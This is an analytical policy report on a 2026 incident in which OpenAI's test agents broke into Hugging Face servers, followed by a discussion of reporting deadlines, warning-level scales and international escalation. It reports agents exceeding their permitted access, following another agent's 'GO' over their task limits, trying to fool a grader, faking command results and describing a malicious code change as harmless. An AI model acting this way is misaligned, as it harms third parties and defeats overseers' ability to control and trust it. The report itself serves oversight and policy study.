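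No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw in each target program, and many of the tasks were impossible to solve that way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Many agents had already worked out the hidden data by cheating. In their reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained answers, so they looked for ways to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

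The investigators concluded that agents joined the attack even though their reasoning identified it as outside their task. Other agents' messages influenced them. OpenAI describes one episode in which an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, and another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents in some settings, but the investigators could not examine whether that training explained the obedience. The evidence rules out a human instruction, but an individual agent may have taken part because another agent asked it to.

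OpenAI reports that its agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained limited internal data. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets that its users see.

Of these checks, the outside investigation did least to establish how likely the behaviour was to recur. Its terms excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced it. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, which was a sensible way to contain it but meant the investigators could not query it.

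In OpenAI's experiments, its models were more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that customers use. This is encouraging for deployed agents, but OpenAI ran and reported the experiments itself. The evidence that the failure can recur in tests is stronger. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations in tests, and Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

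### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time. One summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description. The team noticed no case of the model deliberately misleading them, but could not rule it out.

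Accounts of the logs also appear to disagree. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked the results of some commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All of these cases were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI means that its logs accurately recorded whatever the agents' tools returned, including fake results. An investigator who read such a log would still be misled about what the agent had done.

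The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI set the dates under review and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators acknowledge that they considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

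Critics thought the terms were too narrow. Nolan quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who pointed out that groups like METR depend on the companies for continued access. He wanted dozens of fully independent people with as much time and access as they needed. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the review to a plane crash inquiry whose investigators arrive after somebody has destroyed the wreckage. That comparison overstates the loss of evidence, since most of the transcripts survived. The criticism of the scope is fair, because the investigators could not assess how OpenAI had handled earlier signs of trouble or the compromise of its own systems after 13 July. The public therefore has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account to judge whether anyone missed a warning.

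### Whether there was a warning

By OpenAI's own account, its staff saw several signs before the attack:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. These were training runs, and agents had been leaving notes for one another since 12 May.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
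- On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Staff discovered the next day that someone or something had gained administrator access to the affected system. They took it offline, repaired the flaw and rebuilt the system, which also erased the board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board the next day.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

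OpenAI's agents were also passing messages to one another on DseWiki in May and June. Visits to the wiki from internet addresses registered to OpenAI began on 21 June, 20 days before agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

The internal signs are the main reason to think an earlier report would have helped. They involved the same kinds of test, improvised communication and escape to the internet as the later attack. On 26 May, agents had also used login tokens that other people had left exposed online to create material on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no connection between that activity and the July attack, but if it had traced the activity, it could have warned Hugging Face 46 days before agents entered its servers. Writing a report for an outside body might also have brought together the team that had seen the board in May and the leaders who had not heard of it in July.

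The best opportunity was probably the pause from 5 to 7 July. OpenAI had already interrupted some of its tests and was deciding when to restart them. An outsider who knew about both the board and the internet access could have asked what would stop the agents from finding another way out. The repairs closed the route the agents had used, but their tasks were still impossible, and they still had a reason to look for another.

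An earlier warning might not have prevented the break-in. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew about the message board and the scanning but let the test continue, so the problem was at least partly one of judgement. A regulator with less information might also have let it continue. OpenAI now says that its expanded monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it expanded that monitoring after it knew what to look for.

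The wiki was a weaker warning than it looks in hindsight. The agents using it were collecting statistics, not testing their ability to hack, and OpenAI told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face. The sources in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026) date officials' knowledge of the wiki only to some weeks before 4 September, which may have been after the attack. The visits in June suggest that somebody at the company knew earlier, but not that anyone responsible for the cybersecurity tests did.

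The reporting rules would not have solved the problem either. They did not require near misses to be reported, and even a duty that covered them would have needed a short deadline. A 15-day deadline counted from the alert on 27 June would have expired on 12 July, when agents were already inside Hugging Face. A five-day deadline counted from the discovery of the compromised system on 5 July would have expired on 10 July, one day before the break-in. The EU's AI Office could not yet use its enforcement powers in July.

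An earlier report could therefore have helped, but only if it had quickly reached someone willing to challenge the restart of the tests. The late-May signs would have left enough time even under a 15-day limit, but they looked the least alarming when they occurred.

### How long the delays were

The table gives the known dates of occurrence, detection, notification and publication for each case. Notification here includes telling an affected party.

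| Case | Occurrence | Detection | Notification | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (test) | 9–13 July | Hugging Face by 13 July; OpenAI 19–20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| DseWiki (training or testing) | 24 May to 2 July | Possibly 21 June, when OpenAI addresses visited | European Commission by 7 September | 4 September |
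| Anthropic's first three known intrusions (tests) | From April | Late July | Commission before publication | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion (test) | January | August | Unclear | By 9 September |
| Australian Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear | About a month after detection | By late November |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | 72 days later | Unclear | Unclear |
| US visa forms (test) | May to August | Unclear | Anthropic told the government; date unclear | October |

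Gemini's intrusions became public in September, but a publication date alone does not reveal how long a company took to notice or report them.

In the cases with usable dates, the time before detection is usually much longer than the time after it. Anthropic's January intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months. Legal deadlines run from discovery, so the 72 days in Philadelphia would not count as a delay under California's 15-day limit, New York's 72-hour limit or the EU Code's limits, even if a false tip were a reportable event. The Medicare case is the clear exception, since OpenAI knew about the breach for a month before telling the government.

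Shorter deadlines would help with cases like Medicare's. For the others, a regulator would need companies to search their records regularly, for example by checking every test for unexpected internet access.

Early publication also helps others detect failures. Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July gave OpenAI something to compare with its own alert three days later. OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, prompted Anthropic to review its past tests, and the review uncovered intrusions dating back to April. Had Hugging Face waited until it knew who was responsible, both discoveries might have come later.

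### Warning levels

In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes a scale for loss of control. It borrows the method that intelligence agencies use to watch for an approaching attack, which is to list signs in advance and then record evidence that they have appeared. The seven signs are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal that differs from the intended one, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

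| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs in research, testing or production |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in production, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents, at least three signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
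| 5, emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, and harm at scale |

The Hugging Face breach is hard to place on this scale. The agents were in a test, which suggests level 1. But they broke into another company's production servers, and the case involved deception, unauthorised resources, concealment and measurable harm, which point to level 4. It did not involve widespread production incidents, however, and the published wording leaves open whether a case must meet every condition of a level or only some. Before using the scale, a regulator would have to settle that question and decide whether the level depends on where the agents were running or on which systems they affected. Otherwise, two officials could give the same event very different levels.

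Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level. They warn that loss of control may happen in ways nobody has foreseen, that systems may already be in wide use by level 4, and that AI may act faster than people can respond. The scale does not assign a specific action to each level, so an official who declared level 3 would still have to decide what to do.

### When to involve other countries

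*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower decision of whether an incident needs an international response. Its procedure has three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries should coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

An assessor works through eight criteria. The incident must have AI among its causes and must not be excluded, for example as a military use. The assessor then escalates three kinds of event even if nobody has yet been harmed: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of control by the developer. For anything else, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause, rates the harm, and checks whether it is spreading across borders or is irreversible. A near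 miss that exposes a weakness elsewhere can still produce an alert.

Gomez and colleagues took the idea of automatic triggers from the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. They argue that a developer may see the dangerous event but not its consequences, while the people who could see the consequences do not know about the event, so waiting for proof of harm means waiting for information that nobody has.

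In a trial on ten documented cases, the procedure led to escalation in five, an alert in two and a discard in three. One alert concerned the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer in a blog post. One discarded case concerned OpenAI's alleged failure to tell the authorities about violent conversations that its systems had flagged, after which the user carried out a school shooting. The procedure discarded this case because AI had been a possible means of detection and not a cause, so it would not pick up a missed warning of this kind.

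Ten cases are too few to measure how often the procedure would raise a false alarm, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge some cases differently. The paper is also inconsistent about two of the cases that escalated. It says that they passed the test for severe harm, but also that neither reached the required level in any single category.

If the automatic trigger for loss of control had applied to OpenAI, it might have led to escalation in late June, when agents first gained administrator access to an internal system. But the company reportedly told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Other governments would probably stop paying attention if each of those cases triggered an international response. The trigger needs to be defined to distinguish an agent that briefly exceeds its limits from one its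 developer can't stop.

For ongoing harms, such as many small failures across millions of users, Gomez and colleagues propose setting a tolerance, as banks do for fraud. A regulator would accept a normal rate of harm and respond when the rate rises sharply. This approach would suit unwanted file deletions by coding agents, but it requires figures on agent use that developers have not published.

### False alarms and late action

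A regulator can act on a less certain warning when the response costs less. Suppose that pausing a test costs a company $1 million and that a break-in would cost its victims $50 million (both figures are invented). If a pause would prevent the break-in, it is worth ordering whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds one in 50. But at that threshold, up to 49 alarms in 50 could be false, and people who see that many false alarms learn to ignore them. Cheap responses are useful because a regulator can order them repeatedly without people learning to ignore its warnings.

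Asking the developer a private question requires little more than a record that appears authentic. Privately warning a likely victim also requires some idea of what the agent is doing, but not whose agent it is. For example, Hugging Face could have cancelled exposed credentials without knowing which company's agents had found them. A public warning that names a product needs firm attribution, because a mistake could harm an innocent company, but it can be issued before the cause is known. An order to stop a test or withdraw a model should normally wait for evidence of how severe the failure is and how likely it is to happen again, unless the possible harm is so large or irreversible that waiting would be worse.

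OpenAI has changed its default since the breach. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. In June, staff let the test continue after tracing the alert to it. The new rule will interrupt some harmless work, which is a small drawback for tests that involve hacking. OpenAI can apply the rule far faster than any authority could, but outsiders have no regular way to check that it does.

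Regulators' powers to act are uneven. Since August, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, require corrective measures and restrict a model's availability, although lawyers dispute whether this covers models a company has never released. In the United States, California's attorney general can subpoena a company and go to court, which is slow but can reveal facts the company would not volunteer. No federal agency has a clear power to make a developer report an escape or pause a test after one. OpenAI had refused to answer Representative Pat Ryan's questions about similar cases, and he promised hearings if Democrats won the House in November. Democrats won, and House committees will be able to issue subpoenas from January.
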